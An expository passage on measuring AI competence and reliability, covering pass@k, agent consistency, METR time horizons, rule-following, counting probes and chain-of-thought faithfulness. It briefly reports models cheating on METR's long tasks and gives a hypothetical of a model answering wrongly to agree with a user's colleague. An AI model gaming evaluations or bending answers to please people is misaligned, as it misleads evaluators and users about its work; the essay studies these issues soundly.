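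A fixed prompt causes a similar problem, because 299 successes with one wording don't show that the model would succeed with another. For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o paraphrase each task in two agent benchmarks five times. When the wording changed, most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, where a model handles requests from simulated customers, but several lost a lot on GAIA, the test of general assistants. The researchers suggest that a slight misreading does less damage on τ-bench because its tasks allow few valid courses of action.

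With deterministic decoding, the software always picks the most probable token. If the calculations inside the model also come out the same each time, asking one question 299 times only repeats the first result. But real servers process requests in batches of varying size, which can change the order of additions and therefore the rounding, and occasionally a different token becomes the most probable. Rabanser and colleagues turned off random token selection wherever the provider allowed it and still expected runs to differ for these reasons. They warn that their results may overestimate the reliability of agents that use it.

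### Whether a thousand attempts reveal a hidden capacity

Some researchers use pass@k with a very large $k$ to find out what a model could possibly do. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained further using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The base models had only been pretrained, except in the programming and image tests, where they had already had some further training. The reinforcement learning versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at $k = 128$.

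Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, and narrows the range of problems it can solve at all.

A model that gets many attempts at a problem may get one right by guessing. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked one at random would be right at least once in 1,024 attempts with probability $1-0.999^{1024}$, or about 64%. Real models don't guess uniformly, but one correct answer in 1,024 attempts can still be weak evidence that a model is reliable.

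Yue and colleagues anticipated this and read the chains of thought by hand for the hardest problems each model solved, those it got right less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K's word problems, the base model produced at least one correct chain for 24 of 25 such problems. On the 2024 AIME, it did so for five of six, leaving out an ambiguous case. They also tested the models on programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible.

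Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied with a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K. It uses the same estimate as pass@k, except that $c$ counts only attempts with a right answer and an accurate, complete chain of thought. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after reinforcement learning. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, DAPO-Qwen-32B stayed clearly ahead at every $K$ up to 1,024. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because that competition took place after the base model's training data cutoff.

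The reply's results are less general than its title suggests. The advantage was much smaller on two easier sets of problems, and there was none on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute the Minerva result to training on mathematics with whole-number answers. They also used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge each chain several times, and reviewed some of its verdicts by hand. But a judge that wrongly passes a small share of bad chains will quite often pass at least one among 1,024. The judge might also reject sound but terse solutions as incomplete, and a base model may well write more of these.

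Both findings could be right. Base models seem to reach some AIME answers through bad reasoning and, on rare occasions, to solve some hard problems with valid reasoning. Neither finding shows that a base model is competent in the sense that matters to its users. On Harding and Sharadin's account, an ability requires reliable success under some set of conditions, and one success in 1,024 attempts isn't reliable. That one success is useful if something else, such as a set of software tests, can identify it, but it doesn't help a bookkeeper who has 1,024 different balances and no way to check them.

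### Repeated trials of agents

Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the τ-bench tasks in 2024. Its pass^8 on the retail tasks, meaning the probability that it completes the same task in all of eight attempts, was below 25%. Models have improved a great deal since then, so it is more interesting to ask whether they have also become more consistent.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted every task five times. There were 165 tasks from GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, whose other 24 airline tasks contained errors. For each task they took the share of successful runs, $\hat p$, and calculated

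$$(2\hat p-1)^2$$

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. Outcome consistency is the average of these scores over all tasks. It was low for all the models, including the newest. A broader reliability score, which also covers how well agents handle changes of wording and judge their own chances of success, rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA.

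With only five runs, the formula overstates consistency, which makes the low scores more worrying. A model with a 50% chance of success on each run should score 0 but would average 0.2.

On the other hand, the formula gives a model full marks for consistency on a task it always fails. If a new model solves half the time a task that its predecessor never solved, its consistency on that task falls from 1 towards 0, even though it has improved. This could explain part of the missing progress, and perhaps also why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. It can't explain everything, because pass@k and pass^k, which give no credit for failure, also diverged. *SEATauBench* (2026), a version of the test for Southeast Asian languages, avoids the problem by dividing pass^k by the ordinary success rate. For a model that is right 90% of the time on every task, this ratio over eight trials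 is 0.43/0.9, or about 0.48.

Rabanser and colleagues point out that two models with the same accuracy can differ in whether anyone can predict their failures. They accept that a model capable enough to be perfectly accurate would also be reliable, but note that current agents are far from perfect accuracy.

### METR's 50% and 80% horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task an agent can complete. Its time horizon is based on the time a human expert needs for the task, unlike a horizon length in steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Each agent attempts over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, six times each. METR then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the expert's time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

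Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives both horizons for six models, from METR's data file as of October 6, 2026. All the horizons come from Time Horizon 1.1, the task set METR introduced in January 2026. METR logged its last update in May. The last two columns give the 95% confidence intervals.

| Model and release date | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Interval at 50% | Interval at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
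| Claude Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 | 2.7–10.4 hours | 21–105 minutes |
| GPT-5.2, Dec 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 | 3.3–13.6 hours | 32–132 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 | 5.3–60.6 hours | 27–170 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Feb 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 | 3.9–11.6 hours | 52–159 minutes |
| GPT-5.4, Mar 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 | 3.1–12.8 hours | 24–109 minutes |
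| Claude Mythos Preview (early), Apr 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 | 8.5–55.1 hours | 1.6–6.7 hours |

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% cuts a model's horizon to between a quarter and a tenth of its length, and can also change how models rank. Claude Opus 4.6 has about twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2 but almost the same 80% horizon, and Gemini 3.1 Pro overtakes Claude Opus 4.6 at 80%. The intervals overlap so much that none of these rankings is secure, and METR considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. *AI Doubling Rate* notes that METR calculates the intervals by resampling families of tasks as well as single tasks and attempts, so they allow for related test items.

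METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. If METR's fitted logistic curve is extended, with task length on a logarithmic scale, the 99% horizon would be about 20 seconds for Claude Opus 4.6 and about three and a half minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. These figures are extrapolations rather than measurements, and they depend entirely on the shape of the curve.

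*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes. This is compatible with what Rabanser and colleagues found, although it sounds like the opposite. A model that makes fewer mistakes per step can finish longer tasks, but the outcome is again uncertain on tasks near its new limit.

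A success also has to be genuine. Metavert reports that METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. Cheating made the 50% horizon unusable for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, because the horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

These figures predate METR's November 2026 update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on work that called for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

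### Whether half the time is enough

A bookkeeper would not call an assistant competent if half of the assistant's reconciliations were wrong. At that rate, the chance of getting ten in a row right is about one in a thousand. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, complains that the 80% horizons are much more modest than the famous 50% ones, and that people put too much confidence even in the 80% horizons because the tasks are tidier than real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own internal tasks grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. This is stronger evidence against the extrapolations than against the 50% threshold.

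There is also a good case that a model can be competent even if it succeeds only half the time. What that success rate shows depends on how often guessing would succeed. Guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, but it would essentially never produce a correct MD5 digest, so a model that produces the correct digest half the time must be able to carry out the procedure. Human experts don't always succeed either. METR bases most of its task lengths on only the successful human attempts, so a "two-hour task" isn't one that every expert finishes in two hours. And where a reliable check exists, a model that succeeds half the time on every task can try again, and seven attempts raise its chance of success to over 99%.

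How much retrying helps depends on whether a model fails occasionally on many tasks or every time on some. METR estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying could fix failures in the mixed third, but would probably do little for the tasks it always failed.

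The 50% figure averages tasks on which GPT-5 could fairly be called competent with tasks on which it could not. An evaluator who wants to call a model competent should do so task by task, and require a higher success rate where errors do more harm. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant whose work a person reviews, yet unacceptable working on its own. Even for the tasks that GPT-5 always completed, six successes out of six support only the claim that it is at least about 61% reliable.

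## Whether correct answers show that the general rule was learned

A model that gets 299 randomly chosen two-digit sums right is very probably reliable on two-digit sums, but it may not have learned addition. Its method might work only for short numbers, or fail in some rare case that the test missed. Inferring competence from correct answers therefore also assumes that the model used a general rule to produce them.

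### Kripke's quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke discussed an extreme version of this doubt in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 and who now answers 125 when asked for 68 + 57. A sceptic objects that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" this person has always meant "quus":

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x,y<57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

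Every sum the person has done so far fits both rules. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* explains, the sceptic has no quarrel with the person's arithmetic or memory. He wants to know what fact about the person makes it true that they meant addition. (Kripke was setting out an argument he found in Wittgenstein and didn't endorse it himself, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*.)

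One reply to the sceptic is that the person meant addition because they were disposed to give the sum, and they would have had this disposition even if nobody had ever asked them for 68 + 57. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* lists this appeal to dispositions as one of the two most widely discussed direct answers to the sceptic. It is close to the idea that competence is what a system would do under suitable conditions.

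One of the three objections Kripke's sceptic raises against dispositionalism is that a person's dispositions are finite. Nobody can add numbers too long to read in a lifetime, so a person's dispositions also fit a rule that gives the sum for manageable numbers and 5 for all others. The dispositionalist can reply that the person would add the longer numbers under ideal conditions, such as with a much bigger brain. But nobody knows what someone with such a brain would do, and stipulating that they would carry out their intention to add assumes that they meant addition, which is the point in dispute.

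The sceptic also points out that people can be disposed to make mistakes. Suppose someone reliably answers 10 to 6 + 5 and 11 to 6 + 6. If their dispositions fix what they mean, they are correctly following some other rule rather than adding badly. His most basic objection is that a disposition only describes what a person will answer, whereas meaning addition by "+" settles what they ought to answer.

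Evaluators of a language model can set aside the objections about mistakes and about what one ought to answer, because they decide what counts as a correct answer. If the task is addition, 10 is the wrong answer to 6 + 5, whatever the model "means". The objection about finite dispositions is harder to avoid, because every test record is finite and models tend to fail once inputs are long enough. Evaluators still have to ask whether the model has the general rule and executes it imperfectly, or has a narrower rule that covers only shorter inputs.

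### Ruling out the rivals that matter

In practice an evaluator needs to exclude only the plausible rivals. Quus itself is easy to catch, since it gives 5 for 36 + 59. Of the 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, quus agrees with addition on only $47^2 = 2{,}209$, so ten random sums would almost certainly expose it. More generally, if a rival rule differs from addition on a share $\delta$ of the inputs, the chance that $n$ random tests all miss the difference is

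$$(1-\delta)^n$$

If a model answers 299 test questions without an error, an evaluator can reject, at 95% confidence, any rival rule that differs from the general rule on more than 1% of the inputs. This conclusion holds only for the range from which the evaluator drew the tests. A version of quus that matches addition up to a trillion but not above it would pass every two-digit test.

A system's training makes some wrong rules more likely than others. Nothing in ordinary text would lead a network to treat 57 specially, but it is much more likely to fail on numbers just longer than any in its training data. In *Show Your Work*, the models without a scratchpad trained on sums of up to eight digits and failed completely at nine. So it makes sense to test beyond the lengths a model has probably practised, and to choose inputs where known wrong rules would give different answers.

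### Benny

A student in an ordinary school can pass many tests while using wrong rules. *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes one such student, a twelve-year-old boy who learned mathematics from worksheets at his own pace. An aide marked his tests against an answer key, and he moved on if he scored 80% or more. Benny was one of the fastest in his class, and his teacher considered him one of her best pupils.

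Erlwanger asked Benny to explain his work and found that he had his own rules. To add or multiply decimals, Benny treated the digits as whole numbers and then gave the result as many decimal places as the original numbers had in total. This rule is correct for multiplication, so he got 8 × 0.4 = 3.2, but for addition it gave him 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.07. To turn a fraction into a decimal, he added the numerator and denominator and put a decimal point in the sum, so 5/10 became 1.5. He knew that 4/11 and 11/4 both came out as 1.5 and saw nothing wrong with that.

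Benny's rule for decimals would have gotten every answer right on a worksheet containing only multiplication. But many of the answers he gave were wrong, and he advanced partly by looking for a pattern in the key when he scored below 80% and changing his answers to match it. The key also listed just one form of each answer, so some correct answers, such as 2/4 in place of 1/2, were marked wrong. Benny concluded that his other answers marked wrong were correct too. His case is therefore better evidence against marking by a key than for the idea that a wrong rule can fit every correct answer.

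An interviewer exposed Benny's rules by choosing the problems and asking for his reasons. Benny also ran into a contradiction when measuring heights. He and a friend were 157.5 cm and 145.5 cm tall, and he knew that these added up to 303.0 cm, but his rule gave 30.30.

An evaluator can easily copy Erlwanger's choice of problems. The 101 malrules that Chen and colleagues turned into programs would be a good source of such problems, since each predicts particular wrong answers. Asking a language model for its reasons works less well, because it may state the right rule and then not follow it.

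### Counting a row of identical letters

If we tell Kripke's sceptic that adding is just putting two heaps of marbles together and counting them all, the sceptic can reply that perhaps "count" has always meant "quount", which agrees with counting only in the cases so far. Language models do something that looks rather like quounting. *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested 205 models on rows of identical letters, and every measurement that could be completed ended with the model losing count.

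Dai and Fan asked the model to count the occurrences of "a" in a sequence such as "a, a, a, a" and return a single whole number. They tested every length in turn, starting from one, and gave the model one attempt at each and no tools. They counted only exact answers as correct.

They define counting capacity as the length beyond which a model stops giving the exact answer more often than not. To find it, they assume that the model has one success rate, $p_1$, up to some length and another, $p_2$, above it, with

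$$p_1 > \tfrac12 > p_2$$

Suppose a test covers $n$ lengths. A cut after the first $k$ leaves $m=n-k$ lengths above it. If the model was right at $a$ of the lengths up to the cut and at $b$ of those above, the best estimates of $p_1$ and $p_2$ are $a/k$ and $b/m$. With these estimates, the probability of the whole record is

$$\left(\frac{a}{k}\right)^{a}\left(1-\frac{a}{k}\right)^{k-a}\left(\frac{b}{m}\right)^{b}\left(1-\frac{b}{m}\right)^{m-b}$$

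The log-likelihood is the logarithm of this probability, and the counting capacity is the cut that maximizes it. Dai and Fan accept the cut only if its log-likelihood exceeds that of a single constant success rate by more than $\ln n$.

For example, suppose a model is right at every length up to 40 except 17, and wrong at every length from 41 to 60 except 50. A cut at 40 gives a log-likelihood of about −8.6, while a constant success rate of two thirds gives −38.2. The improvement of 29.5 is far above $\ln 60$ (about 4.1), so the counting capacity is 40. The method doesn't allow a cut at 16, just before the first mistake, because the model is right at 24 of the 44 lengths above it. In the real records, nearly every model also gave right answers at some lengths beyond its first mistake.

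Dai and Fan made 296 measurements, because they tested many models both with and without reasoning. In 256 of them, wrong answers set the limit. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627, by Claude Opus 4 with reasoning. In most of the other 40, the model reached the output cap of 8,192 tokens first, so those measurements give only a lower bound.

The models' counting accuracy fell abruptly as length increased. Claude Fable 5, from 2026, was right at all but a few lengths up to 317, but by about 345 it was wrong at least 80% of the time. In the models that Dai and Fan retested, the success rate typically fell from 80% to 20% over a range of lengths about one tenth of the model's capacity. Repeated tests of the same model gave fairly similar capacities, although a single test could differ from the others by 20 to 30%.

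Newer models aren't reliably better. The median was 35 for four models from 2023, 27 for 2024, 44 for 2025 and 56 for 2026. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 622, but Claude Opus 4.7 reached only 156 and Claude Opus 5 reached 132. These lower scores probably don't mean that Anthropic's later models understand counting less well.

### Changing the letter or the separator

A rule like "add one for each item" doesn't depend on what the items are. Dai and Fan tested whether the counting of 16 models depended on the items by trying eleven combinations of symbol and separator. The table gives some of the counting capacities.

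| Model | a, with commas | α, with commas | 汉, with commas | a, with spaces | a, with § |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 370 | 96 | 53 | 141 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 351 | 289 | 214 | 217 | 349 |
| GPT-5.4 | 189 | 177 | 219 | 125 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 132 | 132 | 72 | 45 | 128 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89 | 84 | 69 | 42 | 19 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted 370 letters separated by commas but only 42 separated by section signs. Differences in token count explain hardly any of these shifts. The models' ranking mostly stayed the same across versions of the task, and the choice of model accounted for about 77% of the variation (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 6% for the choice of symbols. Among six open models with more similar capacities, the choice of symbols mattered much more, accounting for 30% of the variation, compared with 39% for the choice of model.

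These results are evidence against the models applying one abstract counting rule to any input. They also fit badly with a "quount" rule that stops at a fixed number, because the stopping point changes with the punctuation. The models seem better described as keeping a tally that becomes unreliable sooner for some inputs than for others.

Some of Gemini 3.7 Flash's mistakes look more like counting in batches and losing one than like guessing. Past its limit, 32 of its 47 wrong answers were exactly 100 too low. When it had to give only the last digit of the count, it was right 233 times out of 240, at lengths up to 479. It made the same mistake when it had to spell the number out in words, so the error doesn't arise when it writes the final answer, though it could still arise in the reasoning before that.

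### Why reasoning didn't help

The test is rather harsh for non-reasoning models because the prompt forbids any words besides the number, so they have to count without writing anything down. Reasoning models can write as much as the output limit allows, so it is more surprising that they did no better. Dai and Fan tested 77 models with reasoning on and off, and the median change from turning it on was zero, though it typically used 224 times as many tokens. Quadrupling the output limit for the 16 reasoning models that had exhausted it moved the median change to only one item.

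Dai and Fan's explanation is that a written note helps only if the model can tell which part of the input it belongs to. A person counting a row of letters can tick them off, whereas a model can write "37" but nothing in the row distinguishes the 37th letter from the 38th. In 247 of the 697 wrong chains of thought they examined, the model wrote out its own list of items and counted that list instead. Some of these lists ran past the end of the original row, and others stopped at a round number.

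If this is right, models should do much better when each step has its own label. Dai and Fan tested three models on three tasks of this kind. In one, the model had to follow a shuffled chain of links, each pointing from one word to another, and in another it had to keep a running total. In the third, the prompt gave the rules of a four-state automaton, a machine whose next state depends on its current state and the next input word, and the model had to work out the final state.

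Claude Sonnet 5 could count only 89 letters, but it followed chains of up to 299 links and still kept totals correctly at 320 updates, where the test ended. It also ran the automaton for up to 320 steps with 88% accuracy. GPT-5.6 Terra, with a counting capacity of 115, reached 320 on all three tasks without collapsing. So in these two models the counting limit isn't a general limit on how many times they can apply a rule. The results for Gemini 3.7 Flash are less informative, because its counting capacity was 352 and the other tests stopped at 320. It stopped keeping totals correctly at 276 updates, below its counting capacity.

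Copying was also easier than counting. Claude Sonnet 5 could exactly copy rows of up to 448 letters, five times as many as it could count. It might have counted further if the prompt had told it to number each letter as it copied. Dai and Fan found no prompt that raised a model's capacity, but they tried little beyond adding neutral text and turning reasoning on. On Harding and Sharadin's account, one prompt that worked reliably would be enough to establish the ability.

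### Looking for the tally inside six models

Dai and Fan also examined the computation inside six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. They fitted linear readouts, which are weighted sums of the numbers a network holds for a token, to match the true count on some sequences, then tested the same weights on others. Within a model's counting capacity, the rounded readout from an early layer gave the exact count 69% to 96% of the time. Past that capacity, the early readout still rose with the true count, though more slowly, and in one model hardly at all. The readout from the last layer fell as the count rose.

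So some information about the count remains after the models start answering wrongly. A readout can't show whether the models use that information, so Dai and Fan also edited the internal states while the models ran. Changing the readable count at the last token of the prompt had essentially no effect on the answer. Shifting it at every letter, from the middle layers onward, changed the answer in three of the six models.

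The most telling edit replaced the states of the last eight to twelve letters with those from a row of a different length, and then let the row continue. A model that keeps a count should continue from the other row's count. gpt-oss-20b continued from exactly that count in 10 of 13 cases, Gemma 4 26B in 9 of 20 and gpt-oss-120b in 7 of 18. Control edits that left the count the same changed nothing. This is decent evidence that these three models can add to a stored count, as the counting rule requires, but not that they can do so without limit.

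### From an illusion to a hypothesis

In May 2026, Dai and Fan, in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, had drawn a much stronger conclusion from an earlier round of tests. They compared the models to people counting on their fingers, and wrote that once the internal states run out, "the illusion of rule following disappears". They took this to show that no current model can stably execute even simple learned rules. (The earlier capacities aren't comparable with the later ones, because that test allowed an average error of up to 5%.)

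A limit on counting doesn't support such a broad claim. Someone who loses count of 300 identical letters may still know how to count. Two models also applied simple rules hundreds of times on the chains and automata, which appear only in the later version.

The later version more cautiously treats the link between counting and long tasks as a hypothesis, and does not claim that counting well is necessary or sufficient for them. The main evidence for the hypothesis is a correlation of 0.74 between counting capacity and METR's time horizon across 24 models, after controlling for general capability. But Dai and Fan found this correlation by screening 66 benchmarks, and it is unclear whether adding counting capacity to a general capability index improves predictions of the horizon.

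### Changing the question and keeping the procedure

Swapping one letter for another is a perturbation test, in which researchers change a problem but keep the procedure that solves it. They can change the numbers, the wording or a convention such as the number base. These tests can also detect memorisation, because having memorised that 36 + 59 = 95 doesn't help with 38 + 59. Published test questions often end up in training data along with their answers, and a model can then output a stored answer, as Block's table machine does.

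Several well-known tests of this kind used models that are now old. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues trained GPT-3 on multiplications up to a certain size. The model did well on new problems of those sizes and failed almost completely on larger ones. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed the conventions of familiar tasks, for instance by asking for sums in base nine. GPT-4 did much worse than under the usual conventions.

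*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K word problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Most models lost some accuracy, although GPT-4o's hardly changed. Adding irrelevant remarks to the problems lowered accuracy more. In a problem about how many kiwis someone had picked, the added remark was that five of them were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five.

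Early reasoning models still did worse when problems were changed. *Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) changed the variables and constants in university competition problems. OpenAI's o1-preview solved about 42% of the original problems and scored roughly 20 percentage points lower on the changed ones. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) altered hard competition problems so that the original method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 percentage points lower on the altered problems, and some models applied the original method anyway.

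The evidence on models from 2026 is mixed. Rabanser and colleagues' rewordings seriously hurt the performance of several models, but only on one of their two agent benchmarks. Changing a separator still cut some 2026 models' counting capacity by three quarters or more. Neither experiment repeats the number changes of *GSM-Symbolic*, so they don't settle whether the newest models still have that weakness.

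### Missing rule or harder problem

A model that has learned the rule may still score lower on the changed version, because the new problems may be harder. Suppose a model gets each column of a sum right 98% of the time. It will get about 96% of two-column sums right and 92% of four-column sums. If a test replaces two-column sums with four-column ones, a model that applies the same rule throughout should score about four points lower. The drop may also be due to chance, since a model with a true accuracy of 80% will often score four points higher or lower on a particular set of 100 questions.

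Base nine raises a similar problem. The column procedure stays the same, but nearly everyone has practised it only in base ten, and most people would be slow and make mistakes. Wu and colleagues partly dealt with this by checking separately that the model understood the new convention. Looking at the wrong answers also helps. In base nine, 36 + 58 is 105. A model that answers 94 has gone back to base ten, while one that answers 104 has probably followed the right procedure and got one digit wrong. Only the first mistake suggests that the model can't separate the procedure from base ten.

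*MATH-Perturb* is harder to interpret because its larger changes to the problems require a different method. A drop in accuracy might show that a model relies on familiar methods, or only that the new problems are more difficult. The kiwi problem tests whether a model ignores an irrelevant number. School problems rarely include one, so a model that has learned to use every number might subtract the five even if its arithmetic is perfect.

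Changing a problem in a way that makes it easier can help separate memorisation from difficulty as explanations for failure. If a model solves a word problem with its published numbers but fails when smaller, rounder numbers replace them, difficulty can't be the reason, and memorisation becomes a much better explanation. Doing equally well on many fresh versions is good evidence that a model has learned a general rule over the range those versions cover.

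## Whether the written steps produce the answer

Correct answers to many new problems can show that a model has a general rule, but not that this rule is the one in its written steps. A bookkeeper who can't check a reconciled figure directly might read the model's written steps instead. If every line is right, she will probably trust the figure and expect the model to handle the next pair of ledgers the same way. She is assuming that the model reached its answer through the steps it wrote.

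### Correct, valid and faithful

A trace is valid if every written step follows the rules of the procedure, and faithful if the steps reflect the computation that produced the answer. A correct answer, a valid trace and a faithful trace can each occur without the other two.

Suppose a model recalls from its training that 36 + 59 = 95, and above the answer it writes column steps that include the error 6 + 9 = 14. The answer is correct, but the trace is invalid because of the error and unfaithful because the model didn't use the steps to get the answer.

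Suppose a user asks a model for a sum and mentions that a colleague got 94. The model writes out a correct column addition that ends in 95, then answers 94 to agree with the colleague. The answer is wrong, and the written steps didn't produce it.

A model can also leave out the carry. To add 36 and 59, it writes 6 + 9 = 15, puts down the 5, adds 3 and 5 to get 8, and answers 85. These steps produced the 85, so the trace is faithful even though it is invalid and the answer is wrong.

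The bookkeeper can check the answer with a calculator and the trace line by line, but neither check shows whether the trace is faithful. A trace can affect the answer without being faithful. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, rows of dots helped transformers with some tasks even though the dots didn't describe any steps.

### Searching a maze

It is hard to check a long trace in ordinary English automatically. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this problem by training models to write out the steps of A*, a standard algorithm for finding a path through a maze. A* keeps a list of squares that it has found but not yet explored. It gives each square $n$ the score

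$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of moves from the start and $h(n)$ is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. It repeatedly explores the square with the lowest score and adds that square's neighbours to the list, until it reaches the goal.

The models had about 380 million parameters and were trained on 500,000 mazes, each with an A* trace and a path. A checking program replayed every trace the models wrote and rejected any that included an illegal step, such as exploring a wall, or whose search led to a different path from the one in the answer.

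One model trained on mazes without loops found a correct path through 79.9% of new mazes of the same kind, and 97.7% of those paths came with a valid trace. Another model, trained on grids with randomly placed walls, solved 56.2% of such grids, and 81.1% of those solutions came with a valid trace.

Valmeekam and colleagues take these figures to show that valid traces and correct answers are only loosely connected. That seems too strong for the first model. A trace can run to thousands of tokens, and a single illegal step invalidates it, so 97.7% is a high rate. Judging the strength of the connection also requires comparing the rate among successes with the rate among failures.

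The results on longer searches are more worrying. When a model trained on mazes with traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens was given new mazes in that range, 87.9% of its correct paths had a valid trace. On mazes that needed traces of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it solved only 16.2%, and only 51.8% of those correct paths had a valid trace.

### Steps from someone else's maze

Valmeekam and colleagues then shuffled the training data so that each maze came with its own correct path but a trace from an unrelated maze. Models trained on these swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. On mazes without loops, the swapped model still solved 83.3%, slightly more than the model trained on correct traces. A model trained with no traces solved 10.0%. On the grids with random walls, the swapped model solved 89.1% and the model trained on correct traces solved 56.2%.

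The swapped models can't have benefited from the meaning of the steps, since the steps described a different maze. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistent training data matters more than meaningful data. Models trained on a mixture of correct and swapped traces did worse than models trained on only one kind. Another possibility is that the thousands of extra tokens let the network do useful hidden computation, as the dots did.

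But the experiment doesn't show that the normally trained model ignored its own steps, because swapping the traces before training produces a different model. Two networks can solve the same maze in different ways, one by following its written search and the other by computing a path internally while it writes irrelevant text. To find out whether an existing model relies on its steps, a researcher has to interfere with them while the model is answering.

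With further training that rewarded correct paths, the model trained on random walls went from solving 56.2% of its grids to 89.1%, but the share of its successes with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The model trained on mazes without loops also became more accurate, but its traces stayed about as valid as before. Developers of reasoning models commonly use this kind of reward, so their training could also reduce the share of correct answers that have valid traces.

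### Word problems of increasing length

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, ran similar tests on iGSM, a collection of computer-generated word problems. A typical problem gives the number of manatees in a salt marsh and the number of organs of each kind in a manatee, and asks how many organs there are in the marsh. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23, so 21 + 18 = 16. The program that generates a problem records which quantities each result depends on, so a checker can test whether every step in a model's trace uses the right quantities and gets the arithmetic right.

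Models the size of the smallest GPT-2 were trained on problems that needed up to 15 operations, then tested on problems that needed up to 23. The models differed only in the traces they learned from. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. A program that always answered 0 would score about 15%, because multiplying by zero is common in these problems.

| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
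|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences jumbled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences jumbled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped from other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

For the model trained on correct traces, the share of correct answers reached through an invalid trace rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. About half of the invalid traces at 23 operations had correct format and arithmetic, and their only error was using a quantity that the problem didn't call for. A reader who checked the arithmetic without going back to the problem would have missed this error.

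The details suggest that the written steps were still producing the answers, even when the traces were invalid. At 23 operations, 750 correct answers had invalid traces, and in 377 of them the error was a step that used the wrong quantity. In 234 of those 377 cases the error didn't change the value, and in another 119 the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero. Following the written steps exactly in these 353 cases would also give the right answer, so the traces could be faithful even though they are invalid.

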